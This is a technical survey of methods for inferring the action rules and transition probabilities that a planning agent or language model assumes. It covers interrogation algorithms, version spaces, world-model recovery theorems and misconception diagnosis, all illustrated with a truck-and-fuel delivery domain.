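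A single load would have been enough here, because the candidates already disagree about where p1 is after the first step. With a language model, the second load is still worth asking about, because the model's answers might place p1 outside the depot and still allow the truck to load it there again.

If the candidates had not already agreed on the preconditions, the failed second step would have had two possible explanations. Loading might require the package to be at the depot, or it might require the package not to be in the truck yet. To tell these apart, one could then ask whether t1 can load p1 at the depot when p1 is at the shop.

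For this reason, the algorithm can't always discard a candidate when an action fails, especially early on, when its candidates are still incomplete. Suppose neither candidate has a rule yet about where the package has to be. The algorithm might then propose loading p1 in a state where only the truck is at the depot. The agent can't do this, but the failure doesn't count against either candidate. The algorithm keeps both and looks for a similar state in which the agent can load p1, then changes facts there to find out which ones the action depends on.

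### How many questions it takes

Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops and that every domain model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's own. That means no question of this kind can distinguish the two models, though their files may differ. For example, one version of `load_truck` might also require that the package isn't already in the truck. If a package at the depot is never in a truck, the extra condition makes no difference to any plan.

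For five of the ten domains, the table shows how many questions the algorithm needed and how many entries it might have had to settle.

| Domain | Actions | Possible entries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Barman | 17 | 2,822 | 357 |
| Freecell | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |

One answer can settle several entries, so there are fewer questions than entries. For example, if t1, with an empty tank, can load p1 when no other package is around, loading requires neither fuel nor another package.

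The agents in these tests were programs that followed a hidden PDDL file, so they never made a mistake or changed their answers. The algorithm also recovered the rules of two simulated games from images, using an average of 201 questions for Sokoban and 252 for Doors. For these games, the researchers wrote classifiers that determined from an image whether each predicate was true.

The number of questions is not the main obstacle to using the method on a language model. Few people would answer 535 questions, but a model can answer that many cheaply, each in a separate conversation.

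### Asking which condition failed

Modeling an agent takes far fewer questions if it can explain its failures. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) proposes precondition queries, in which the agent names the conditions that stopped it. Two questions per action are then enough. One finds the action's preconditions by describing a case where it is bound to fail, and the other finds its effects by describing a case where it works. The delivery domain would take six questions.

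For `drive`, the first question could be why t1 can't drive from the depot when it is at the shop with an empty tank. A complete answer is that t1 isn't at the depot and has no fuel.

The tester asks fewer questions, but the agent has to do more work to answer them. An agent with no record of an action's preconditions might have to try the action in every possible state before it could answer. A language model can answer immediately, but asking it this question is little different from asking it to list the preconditions, and it may leave out the same ones. It may also stop at the first obstacle it finds, such as the truck being in the wrong place. The tester can guard against that by fixing each obstacle the model names and asking again, until the model answers that the truck can drive.

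Both methods can test cases that might never come up if we only watched an agent work. Verma and Srivastava give the example of a delivery robot that has only ever carried blue crates. A program that learns from the robot's past deliveries might conclude that a crate has to be blue, while one that can ask questions will try another colour. Similarly, if all of a language model's plans begin with a full tank, they don't show whether the model assumes that driving needs fuel.

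### Using a plan as the answer

*Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a robot that questions a human teammate about how the teammate thinks the robot works. Each question is a small planning problem, and the teammate answers with a plan or just says whether one exists. If *n* preconditions and effects are uncertain, there are 2ⁿ candidate domain models.

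In their example, a new robot can topple over unless it lowers its torso and tucks in its arm before moving. The teammate, who is used to an older robot, may not know this. The robot asks how it should get from room A to room B:

| The teammate's plan | What the plan suggests the teammate assumes |
|---|---|
| Move | Neither condition |
| Crouch, move | The torso must be low |
| Tuck, move | The arm must be tucked |
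| Crouch, tuck, move | Both conditions |

The example has a flaw, though, because its third plan fits two different sets of assumptions. As Grover and colleagues define the actions, tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so a teammate who assumed both conditions could skip the crouch and give that plan. The robot could tell the two sets apart by asking about a case where its arm is already tucked but its torso is still raised.

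This approach suits language models because it uses the assumptions they act on, as a choice between two goals also can. However, it relies on the planner choosing the shortest plan. If a language model added a crouch as a precaution, the robot would wrongly conclude that the model assumed a precondition. In the yes-or-no version, a tester might ask whether a truck with an empty tank and nowhere to refuel can reach the shop. A "yes" should mean that the model assumes driving needs no fuel, but language models often produce plans for impossible tasks, so the answer may be weak evidence of that assumption.

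### Cautious and bold domain models

A tester may have to stop before settling every entry in the domain model. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) offers a way to use a partial result by keeping two versions of the model, one as strict and one as lenient as the evidence allows.

The strict version requires everything that was the case each time an action worked. If *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ are the states in which it worked, including which facts were false, then

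pre(*a*) = *s*₁ ∩ *s*₂ ∩ … ∩ *s*ₙ.

Suppose t1 drives from the depot to the shop with fuel in its tank and p1 on board. After this trip, the strict version of `drive` requires p1 to be in the truck, because p1 was on board for the only trip so far. When t1 makes the same trip without p1, that requirement disappears. The fuel requirement stays until a truck drives without fuel.

The lenient version starts with no preconditions and adds them only when a failure makes them necessary. If t1 can drive with fuel but not with an empty tank, and nothing else differs between the two cases, the lenient version has to add fuel as a precondition.

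The right domain model always lies between the strict and lenient versions, provided the examples are correct and the vocabulary can express it. The strict version may reject plans that would work, while the lenient one may accept plans that would fail. When the two become identical, the program has found the right model. If no candidate fits all the examples, either some of the examples are wrong or the predicates can't describe the rules. Aineto and Scala say that the version space, the set of remaining candidates, has then collapsed.

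The strict version is safe as *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) defines the term. A learned domain model is safe if the real task also allows every action the model allows, and each of those actions leads to the same state in both. Any plan that works in a safe model therefore works in the real task, because each step is allowed and leads to the state the model predicts. A safe model can still be useless, for example if it forbids every action.

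Conditional effects, which can cause latent failures, are much harder to learn. Mordoch and colleagues give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. A program could observe the medicine working in hundreds of patients without learning about the reaction. An effect might depend on any combination of facts, and the researchers prove that the number of examples needed to learn a useful safe domain model can then grow exponentially with the number of facts. Their method needs a person to limit how many facts a condition can involve, and it forbids an action wherever an effect it hasn't ruled out might occur.

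When the examples are a language model's answers, "safe" means only that every plan will work according to the language model. The guarantee covers the real task only if the examples come from the real task. If the language model wrongly answers that a truck can drive with an empty tank, a domain model learned from that answer will allow it too, and some of its plans will fail in practice.

### Putting the questions to a language model

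In the main set-up of the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, the agent carries out each plan in a simulator, and the algorithm reads the result. If a language model ran `drive` this way, the simulator would determine how much fuel was left, so the algorithm would recover the simulator's rules rather than the language model's assumptions.

Verma and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to ask the agent what it thinks would happen. The result then reflects the agent's assessment of itself. For a language model, the question about loading a package twice could look like this:

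```
Truck t1 and package p1 are both at the depot. p1 is not in t1.
t1 has fuel.

Plan:
1. Load p1 into t1 at the depot.
2. Load p1 into t1 at the depot.

How many steps can be carried out before one fails?
For each fact below, say whether it is true at that point:
p1 is at the depot; p1 is at the shop; p1 is in t1;
t1 is at the depot; t1 is at the shop; t1 has fuel.
```

The fixed list of facts lets a program read the answer, though it also hints at what might matter.

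*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023) is an earlier attempt to learn if-then rules from a language model's answers to two kinds of question. One asks whether a particular case fits the rules. The other proposes a complete set of rules and asks whether it is right, and a "no" must include a counterexample. The second kind is likely to be much harder for a language model. Even with single actions, the models in ALPSBench often reported errors that weren't there. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm avoids this problem by asking only about particular plans.

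The algorithm's guarantee depends on conditions that the programs in its tests met but a language model may not. One is that the answers are truthful. Here that means the model's predictions follow from the same assumptions as its plans, and no number of predictions can establish this.

The algorithm also assumes that a single, fixed set of rules lies behind all the answers. The evidence from GPT-4o suggested that a model may instead have a separate stable answer for each kind of question. Suppose a model answers that trucks need fuel, that one trip empties the tank, and that truck t1 can make a round trip and still have fuel. If the algorithm starts with the first two questions, it will conclude that a tank lasts one trip. It will never ask about the round trip, because the trip is impossible under every remaining candidate. If it asks about the round trip early, it will conclude that driving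 uses no fuel. In both cases it produces a consistent domain model that doesn't show the conflict.

The tester can check the reconstruction by asking the model extra questions afterwards and counting how often the reconstruction predicts the answers. In this example, a question about the round trip would expose the problem. The tester should also repeat the process when the provider updates the model, since the old reconstruction may no longer apply.

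The chosen vocabulary also has to be able to express the rules. If a model assumes that a tank lasts two trips, `has_fuel` is true for both a full tank and a half-full one, so no set of entries will fit all the model's answers.

### Coping with unreliable answers

The algorithm never reconsiders a discarded candidate, so one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the right domain model. It also stores each answer and reuses it if the question is repeated, which saves time but prevents it from detecting a change in the answer.

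If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 48 answers for Blocksworld are right is 0.95⁴⁸, or about 9%. If the tester asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, that answer is right about 99.9% of the time, and the chance that all 48 are right rises to about 95%.

| Domain | Chance of no errors, asking once | Chance of no errors, majority of five |
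|---|---|---|
| Gripper (17 questions) | 42% | 98% |
| Blocksworld (48 questions) | 9% | 95% |
| Freecell (535 questions) | Almost 0% | 54% |

Repeating questions removes random slips but not stable mistakes. Stable mistakes can be useful, because the aim is to recover what the model assumes, whether or not it's true. A tester would want to know if the model consistently answers that one tank of fuel lasts forever. That answer is misleading only if the model's assumption about fuel is correct but it always makes the same mistake in working out the plan's result.

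The tester can also avoid questions that the model often gets wrong. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) tested this with arithmetic. To measure error rates, the researchers took many pairs of numbers and asked a language model 20 times per pair whether one number divides the other. They then gave the model a single number and asked which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides it. When they chose numbers with low error rates, the model's failure rate stayed below 10% and was often zero. Ignoring error rates risked failure rates of over 50%, and sometimes 100%. They chose this model because stronger ones made almost no errors on such questions.

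A planner can often find several questions that separate the same two candidates, so a tester could pick the one the model answers most reliably. Without an answer key, though, the tester can measure only how much the answers vary, not how often they're wrong.

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) covers a different kind of variation, in which the actions themselves have random results. In its example, a café robot that tries to pick something up succeeds 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The program again compares candidates that differ in one entry, but it has the robot run each plan several times. It first works out which results are possible, then estimates each one's probability from how often it occurred.

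This method would misread a language model that answers inconsistently. If the model answered in seven out of ten conversations that the tank was empty after a trip, the program would record that driving empties the tank 70% of the time, even though the model may never have assumed that chance was involved.

### Results from language-model agents

A recent version of the method has language models act in simulated environments. It builds on *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021), which described a game-playing agent by what it could achieve, such as defeating a monster, instead of by its individual keystrokes. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents that behave unpredictably. Its program gives an agent short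 tasks, keeps a strict and a lenient description of when the agent succeeds, and then chooses tasks for which the two descriptions predict different results.

One of the agents used GPT-4.1-mini to move around a small grid with keys, locked doors and lava. Another used Llama-3.1-8B to choose what a simulated robot arm should do with four blocks and a cup. Both are small models, and the strongest current ones would probably do much better. These were some of the findings:

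| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Go to the north-west of the grid | The agent succeeded 10% of the time, and it picked up a key and opened a door that it didn't need |
| Get the blue key from the south-west | It succeeded 80% of the time from the north-west, but failed when it started near the key |
| Put the green block on the yellow one | It succeeded about 6% of the time, and 40% of the time it picked up the whole tower |

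Choosing the tasks this way, rather than at random, brought the domain model's predicted probabilities about 60% closer to the agent's real behaviour in the grid and about 20% closer for the robot arm. The arm behaved so erratically that each test revealed less. In theory, the domain model becomes exact with enough tests, as long as the vocabulary can express the agent's behaviour.

A user could learn from these results not to send the agent for a key that is right next to it, a case few people would think to check. But the domain model describes what the agent achieves, which depends only partly on the agent's assumptions. When GPT-4.1-mini opened the unnecessary door, it may have assumed that the door was in the way, or it may have lost track of where it was. Bramblett and colleagues didn't ask it to predict what would happen, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

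## Inferring what a planner assumes from the choices it makes

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm asks a planner to predict what a plan would lead to, but a planner's choice between two options can also reveal what it assumes. Suppose truck t1 has driven to the shop since it last refuelled, and a package at the shop has to get to the depot. The planner can send the package with t1 or with a courier who, according to the prompt, delivers half of all packages. If it picks t1, it is treating the truck's chance of reaching the depot as at least 50%. Offering couriers of different reliability would narrow the figure down.

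This works only if we know what the planner wants. A planner that also wants to save the courier's fee might pick t1 even if it assumes the truck is likely to break down. A classical planning program works out behaviour from a goal and a set of assumptions about the task (a world model). Inverse reinforcement learning methods work out the goal from the behaviour and the world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the remaining case, in which the tester knows the goal and the behaviour but not the world model.

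### What a capable agent's choices must contain

Researchers have proved that if an agent can reach a wide range of multi-step goals nearly as well as possible, its policy must encode how its environment works. The policy determines, to within a known error, each transition probability, which is the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state. A program can recover these probabilities from the agent's choices, so in principle the method would work on a commercial model whose provider keeps its parameters and activations private.

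The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and probabilities that don't change, and that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The delivery domain fails this last condition because a truck with an empty tank is stuck. For this section, we add a `refuel` action that works anywhere and make fuel use uncertain, so that each trip from the depot to the shop empties the tank with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves it full.

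The goal depth *n* is one of two numbers that describe how capable the agent is. It is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a fixed order. For example, "load p1, then reach the shop, then unload p1" has depth 3. If a goal offers alternatives, its depth is that of the longest one.

The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. An agent with a failure rate of 0 can still fail often if the goals are hard enough.

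If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of 0.5 and a goal depth of 201, the error is at most 0.05 if the agent is perfect and 0.07 if its failure rate δ is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the bound returns to 0.05 when the agent can handle goals about ten times as deep. An agent that often fails at very long tasks, but still performs at least a fixed fraction as well as the best possible agent, must therefore have an accurate model of its environment.

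### Reading a probability from either-or goals

To find the probability that a trip empties the tank, the program gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Load p1 first. Then make ten trips from the depot to the shop, each with a full tank at the start, so that at most *k* of them empty it.
- Refuel first. Then make the same ten trips, so that more than *k* of them empty the tank.

The agent can't influence how many trips empty the tank, so the only decision that matters is its first action, which commits it to one alternative. This choice is in effect a bet on the number of trips. The program records the action and moves on to the next value of *k* without waiting for the trips to finish.

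| *k* | Chance that at most *k* trips empty the tank | Chance that more than *k* do | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 92% | Refuel |
| 6 | 22% | 78% | Refuel |
| 7 | 47% | 53% | Refuel |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Load p1 |
| 9 | 94% | 6% | Load p1 |

A perfect agent switches at *k* = 8, so the estimate is 8/10, or 0.8. (One version of the algorithm subtracts half a step, which happens to give exactly 0.75 in this case.) The ten-trip goal has depth 21, because the first action counts as one sub-goal and each trip adds two, one for starting it and one for its outcome. At that depth, the error bound for a perfect agent is 0.14.

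A less capable agent may switch at the wrong point, but not far from the right one. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent could bet either way at *k* = 7, where the two bets have similar chances of success. At 6 it has to bet on "more than", and at 8 on "at most", because the other bet would be less than half as likely to succeed.

The program can start with a *k* in the middle of the range and halve the range after each answer instead of trying every *k*, so a goal with 100 trips takes about seven questions. The number of states is a bigger problem. With one truck, one package and two locations, the delivery domain has 12 states, but with ten packages it has 236,196. A PDDL action covers all of them with one rule, whereas this method estimates a separate probability for each combination of state, action and outcome.

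"At most seven out of ten" is also an awkward goal, because it covers many sequences of outcomes. In their experiments, Richens and colleagues used simpler goals that compare two unbroken runs. For example, the agent could choose between five trips in a row that all empty the tank and a single trip that doesn't. The single trip has a 25% chance, four emptying trips in a row have a 32% chance, and five have a 24% chance. A perfect agent would therefore choose the run of four over the single trip, but the single trip over the run of five. Those two choices alone put the probability that a trip empties the tank between 0.724 and 0.755.

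Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that goals with only two such alternatives are enough to recover every transition probability. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to log *n* / *n*, where *n* is the length of the runs, which is faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound. These goals would also be much easier to put into a prompt for a language model.

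### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Richens and colleagues also proved that no such inference is possible if the agent cares only about what happens right after its first action. Even if it always picks the best action for such goals, any single transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agent has to reach the shop in one step and can take the north road or the south road. If it takes the north road, we can infer that the north road is at least as good as the south road. But the two roads might succeed 99% and 98% of the time, or 2% and 1%. They might also be equally good, which is the case the proof uses. If every action has the same chance of success, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value for that chance.

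Longer goals avoid this problem because both alternatives involve the same uncertain event a different number of times. In the example with the runs, the chance of one emptying trip is *P*, and the chance of five is *P*⁵. The agent has to weigh *P*⁵ against 1 − *P*, so its choice depends on how large *P* is. The courier example instead uses a fixed 50% for comparison, which works only if the planner accepts the figure in the prompt.

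If a tester only asks a language model for its next action in ordinary situations, they may learn which actions it ranks highest but little about why. Asking the model to commit to a longer sequence of actions is more informative.

### Agents that violate the assumptions

Real agents do well at some goals and fail completely at others. One complete failure among the goals the proof relies on raises δ to 1, which makes the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions whether their method would still work. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. At every level of training and every goal depth they tried, the agents failed completely at some goals.

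The method still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. The table shows the average error for some of the agents:

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 200 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error at first, but it then levels off. It levels off at a much higher value for agents with little experience, probably because these agents had learned the wrong probabilities. Each agent estimated the probabilities from its experience, stored them, and chose whichever alternative was more likely by its estimates. Deeper goals let the program infer those estimates more precisely, but couldn't make them more accurate.

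This is encouraging for someone looking for false assumptions, because the program seems to have recovered what each agent had learned, including its mistakes. However, these agents made every choice using a single table of probabilities. The experiments didn't include a language model, which may not have anything like that table.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent meets the original theorem's requirement for a uniform failure rate. They prove that any imperfect agent that chooses its actions from only the current state and goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, if each of an agent's trips succeeds 95% as often as the best possible, its chance of completing 100 trips in a row is less than 1% of the best achievable.

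They therefore certify one transition at a time. An agent might have an accurate model of how trucks use fuel and a poor one of how packages get lost, and a certificate for the first shouldn't depend on the second.

Their questions differ slightly from the original ones. The agent chooses between exactly *r* and exactly *r* + 1 successes in *n* tries, where a success might be a trip that empties the tank. A perfect agent should prefer *r* + 1 if the probability of success is above (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With nine tries, the questions compare the probability with 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If the agent prefers seven successes to both six and eight, its choices imply a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. The estimate is the midpoint, 0.75, which can't be off by more than 0.05.

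An agent with a failure rate δ below 0.5 blurs the marks. The full bound is

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + (δ / (1 − 2δ)) × *P*(1 − *P*).

With *n* = 9 and δ = 0, this gives 1/20, or 0.05. With δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, it gives 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.09. (In the theorem, *n* is called the goal depth, but in the proof it is the number of tries, so nine tries make a goal of depth 19.) For the same number of tries, the bound from Richens and colleagues would be 0.17 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

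With δ = 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, the new bound never drops below 0.03, because its second term doesn't shrink as the number of tries grows. The older bound is therefore tighter beyond about 240 tries.

The certificate also requires the tester to know the true probability. Given δ, the algorithm finds which probabilities are compatible with the agent's choices and issues a certificate only if the true value is among them. In the example with seven successes and δ = 0.1, the true value has to be between 0.68 and 0.82. Lu and colleagues suggest getting it from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements. A tester who has that value already knows how fuel works, and the certificate shows that the agent chooses as if it had roughly the right value.

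Suppose an agent assumes that every trip empties the tank. It will always bet on the larger number of successes, so its choices never switch, and the algorithm does not issue the certificate. This is evidence that something is wrong with how the agent handles fuel. But Lu and colleagues make no claim about the model behind an uncertified transition, because a wrong probability and a planning mistake can lead to the same choices.

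In tests of the method on simulated agents that had learned from 4,000 random steps, certified transitions had lower errors than uncertified ones. The error on certified transitions fell as the number of tries grew, while the error on uncertified ones stayed high. With 100 tries, only 7.3% of transitions passed at the stricter δ = 0.01, compared with 29.2% at δ = 0.1.

In another test, an agent planned routes through a maze of 625 cells. The researchers put a key and a door where the agent had earned certificates, and a pen and paper where it had not. The agent took nearly optimal routes to the key and the door, but it often walked into walls or got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The certificates therefore identified places where the agent could plan reliably, at least in this maze, although the researchers chose the locations to bring out the contrast.

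### Random choices and hidden facts

The original theorem assumes an agent that never varies its choices and can see everything relevant. Language models vary their answers and often have to plan without knowing the full state.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to both cases. For an agent that chooses at random, the program compares how often the agent picks each alternative. The failure rate then has to be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would do at least half as well as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. To measure these frequencies in a language model, a tester would have to give it each choice many times.

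It seems surprising that this extends to hidden facts. Even if the truck has no fuel gauge, an agent that bets well on how often the tank empties must have information about how driving uses fuel. This holds because the goals concern the real tank, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out.

If the goals were about gauge readings instead, and a broken gauge always read "full", the agent could do perfectly without any information about fuel. A tester should therefore phrase the goals in terms of what happens to the truck, not what the model would see on the gauge. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

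### Looking for false assumptions

These theorems limit how far a competent agent's implied model can be from the truth. But an auditor is looking for assumptions that are far from the truth, and an agent that has them may not be competent enough for the theorems to apply.

The conflict is sharpest for fixed rules like those in a PDDL file, where every probability is 0 or 1. In the original delivery domain, a trip always empties the tank. The error bound from Richens and colleagues is zero for such a rule, and a single bet is enough to test it. The agent bets on whether a trip will empty the tank or leave it full. Any agent with a failure rate below 1 has to bet on empty, because the tank can't stay full. An agent that assumes driving uses no fuel will bet on full and always fail. Its failure rate on that goal is therefore 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, even though the bet has exposed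 its wrong assumption.

Richens and colleagues show that one can avoid this problem by assuming that the agent does well according to its own world model, rather than in the real environment. The same algorithm then recovers that model, with the same error bound, whether or not the model is accurate. If the agent bets on a full tank after the trip, the auditor can infer that it assumes driving uses no fuel. The agent doesn't have to plan perfectly, because δ now measures how closely its choices follow its own model. But the auditor has to assume that the agent has such a model and that its choices follow from it.

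A planner's choices can't confirm what it assumes. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would have been good. This doesn't show that the agent assumes that model, because an agent with correct beliefs can also fail.

The program can also miss rare events. Suppose the road to the shop is closed on one trip in 200. An agent that assumes this exact rate would bet that 100 trips would pass without a closure, because the chance of that is 61%. An agent that assumes the road never closes would make the same bet, so the program would estimate the probability of a closure as 0 for both. The first agent would change its bet only if the goal involved at least 139 trips. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited goal depths don't need to learn about improbable transitions, even though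 some of these may matter a great deal to an auditor.

The theorem proves that the policy contains the information in the recovered model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan, and Richens and colleagues avoid any deeper claim about what an agent knows. An auditor who mainly wants to predict the agent's choices may not need to know whether the agent plans this way. It matters more if someone tells the agent the correct fuel rule and expects all its plans to change.

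### Diagnosing a false belief from a faulty plan

A more direct approach is to start from a plan that has gone wrong and work out which false belief would explain it. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents SENSEI, a system that does this for people. It is meant to correct the misunderstanding behind a mistake so that the person avoids similar mistakes later.

SENSEI needs an expert's PDDL model of the task, an expert's plan and the student's plan. It treats the expert's model as a set of blocks, such as the description of one action or the list of objects. One neural network predicts which blocks the student has wrong, and another predicts the student's version of them. A language model then writes that version in PDDL. For a student who seasons an egg with sugar, for example, SENSEI might rewrite the object list to swap the types of salt and sugar.

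To train SENSEI, Hiranaka and colleagues created simulated students by altering the expert's model in three ways. Some students confused two kinds of object. Others ignored a harmful effect, such as a metal brush scratching a pan. Forgetting that driving uses fuel would be the same kind of error. A third group lacked a skill, which the researchers simulated by giving the action a very large penalty. A classical planner then produced each student's plan from the altered model. The researchers trained SENSEI only on students with one misconception, but tested it on students with two or three.

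In the results below, recall is the share of wrong blocks that SENSEI found and rewrote correctly. Precision is the share of flagged blocks that it rewrote correctly. GPT-5.2 had the same expert model and plans in its prompt but was not trained on such students.

| Domain | SENSEI's recall | SENSEI's precision | SENSEI's F1 | GPT-5.2's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast (cooking) | 76% | 66% | 0.71 | 0.13 |
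| Overcooked (a kitchen game) | 83% | 65% | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rover (planetary exploration) | 73% | 46% | 0.56 | 0 |

Finding the wrong blocks was the hard part for SENSEI, which correctly rewrote at least 97% of those it found. The test was relatively easy, because the students' misconceptions had all appeared in training, just in different combinations. In Overcooked, only seven of the 51 blocks were ever wrong. Guessing at random among the blocks that had been wrong in training, then rewriting them with SENSEI's second stage, gave an F1 of 0.28 to 0.46, also well above GPT-5.2's scores. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing in advance which mistakes to expect, but not how well SENSEI would diagnose a new one. Stronger language models than GPT-5.2 have also come out since.

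At these precision levels, between a third and just over half of SENSEI's diagnoses were wrong. A stricter threshold raised precision above 80%, but recall fell to about 60%. An auditor might prefer the looser setting and treat each diagnosis as something to check, since checking a false alarm takes only one more question.

Hiranaka and colleagues also tested SENSEI on 20 people playing Overcooked. They withheld two instructions from each player, such as how to open a locked door, and SENSEI then gave tips based on the player's first attempt. It identified 89.5% of the missing information, with a precision of 55.5%. Players reported an average of 1.90 helpful tips and 1.64 unhelpful ones per session, which fits that precision. Their second attempts were closer to the expert's plan, but every player received tips, so part of the improvement may have come from practice.

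SENSEI would be difficult to use on a language model because it assumes that the planner acts rationally on its beliefs, and because it needs a correct domain model to compare the plan with. An auditor who has a correct domain model can already check the plan for errors with a program like VAL. SENSEI would add a guess about which mistaken rule caused an error, and so about which other plans might contain the same error.

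### Why several false beliefs can fit one plan

The Rover domain shows why such guesses go wrong. The rover has to establish a radio link before it can send data, and the link occupies a shared channel until the rover releases it. A student whose plan never releases the channel may believe that a link doesn't occupy it, may have forgotten that releasing it clears the link, or may believe that releasing it is very costly. Hiranaka and colleagues included all three misconceptions among their simulated students. SENSEI's precision in Rover was low, probably in part because these misconceptions can lead to the same plan, although the domain also had only 13 training plans.

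The last of these explanations could also be a preference. A student may avoid an action because they think it carries a high penalty or because they dislike it. SENSEI's simulated students who lacked a skill were actually planners facing a prohibitive penalty. So if a language model's plan avoids refuelling, the auditor has to consider whether the model assumes the truck has enough fuel or favours plans that save money.

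More plans can separate the explanations if the auditor chooses the problems well. Return to the original fuel rule, under which every trip empties the tank, but keep the `refuel` action. Suppose a planner has sent t1 from the depot to the shop and back without refuelling. Three false beliefs would explain this, and two further problems can tell them apart:

| The planner's belief | Round trip with a full tank | One trip with an empty tank | Three trips with a full tank |
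|---|---|---|---|
| Driving needs no fuel | Doesn't refuel | Doesn't refuel | Doesn't refuel |
| Driving needs fuel but uses none | Doesn't refuel | Refuels first | Doesn't refuel |
| A full tank lasts two trips | Doesn't refuel | Refuels first | Refuels at some point |

Refuelling should have a drawback in these problems, such as taking time or money, because otherwise a planner might do it as a precaution. The drawback must also be small enough that a planner would still refuel to complete the delivery.

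The auditor can only distinguish between explanations that are on the list. The plan for the round trip would also fit a planner that believes the shop refuels every truck that arrives. This planner would refuel before the trip that starts with an empty tank. In the problem with three trips, it would refuel before the third, because the truck would be back at the depot with an empty tank after the second. A planner that believes a full tank lasts two trips would do the same in all three problems. To tell these two planners apart, the auditor could ask for two trips on a route that never stops at the shop. Only the planner that expects the shop to refuel the truck would refuel between the two trips.

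## Comparing what the model says with what it does when it plans

A tester can ask a model what it assumes about a task and check whether its plan for that task relies on the same assumptions. If the model answers that one trip empties the tank but plans two trips without refuelling, its description of the task is a poor guide to its plans, even if the description is correct.

### Running the paired test

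The tester uses two separate conversations. In the first, the tester describes the delivery business and asks the model what each action requires and changes, in PDDL or in prose. In the second, the tester gives the same description and asks for a plan.

A model's plan could match its stated assumptions in a single conversation simply because the model stays consistent with what it has just written. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared models' reports about themselves with their behaviour. Within one session, the two could agree about as well as people's intentions and actions do. Across sessions, agreement disappeared for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but hardly changed for the calibration of a model's honesty. Agreement within one conversation may therefore be weak evidence of agreement in the next.

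Suppose that the package and the truck are at the depot, the tank is full, and the truck can refuel anywhere. The package has to get to the shop, and the truck has to finish at the depot. In the first conversation, the model answers that driving requires fuel and leaves the tank empty. In the second, it writes this plan:

1. Load p1 into t1 at the depot.
2. Drive t1 from the depot to the shop.
3. Unload p1 at the shop.
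4. Drive t1 from the shop to the depot.

To find what the plan takes for granted, the tester starts from the goal and works backwards, using the model's own stated preconditions and effects. If *g* is the set of facts that must be true after action *a*, the set that must be true before it is

*g*′ = (*g* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*).

This works only if *a* doesn't make any fact in *g* false, so del(*a*) ∩ *g* has to be empty.

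| Point in the plan | Facts that must be true |
|---|---|
| After step 4 | package_at p1 shop; truck_at t1 depot |
| Before step 4 | package_at p1 shop; truck_at t1 shop; has_fuel t1 |
| Before step 3 | in_truck p1 t1; truck_at t1 shop; has_fuel t1 |
| Before step 2 | Impossible, because step 2 empties the tank and step 4 needs fuel |

A plan checker working forwards would report a failure at step 4. Working backwards traces the problem to step 2 and shows that the plan depends on the truck still having fuel when it leaves the shop. Several beliefs about fuel could lead to such a plan, and further planning problems can distinguish between them, as in the previous section's example.

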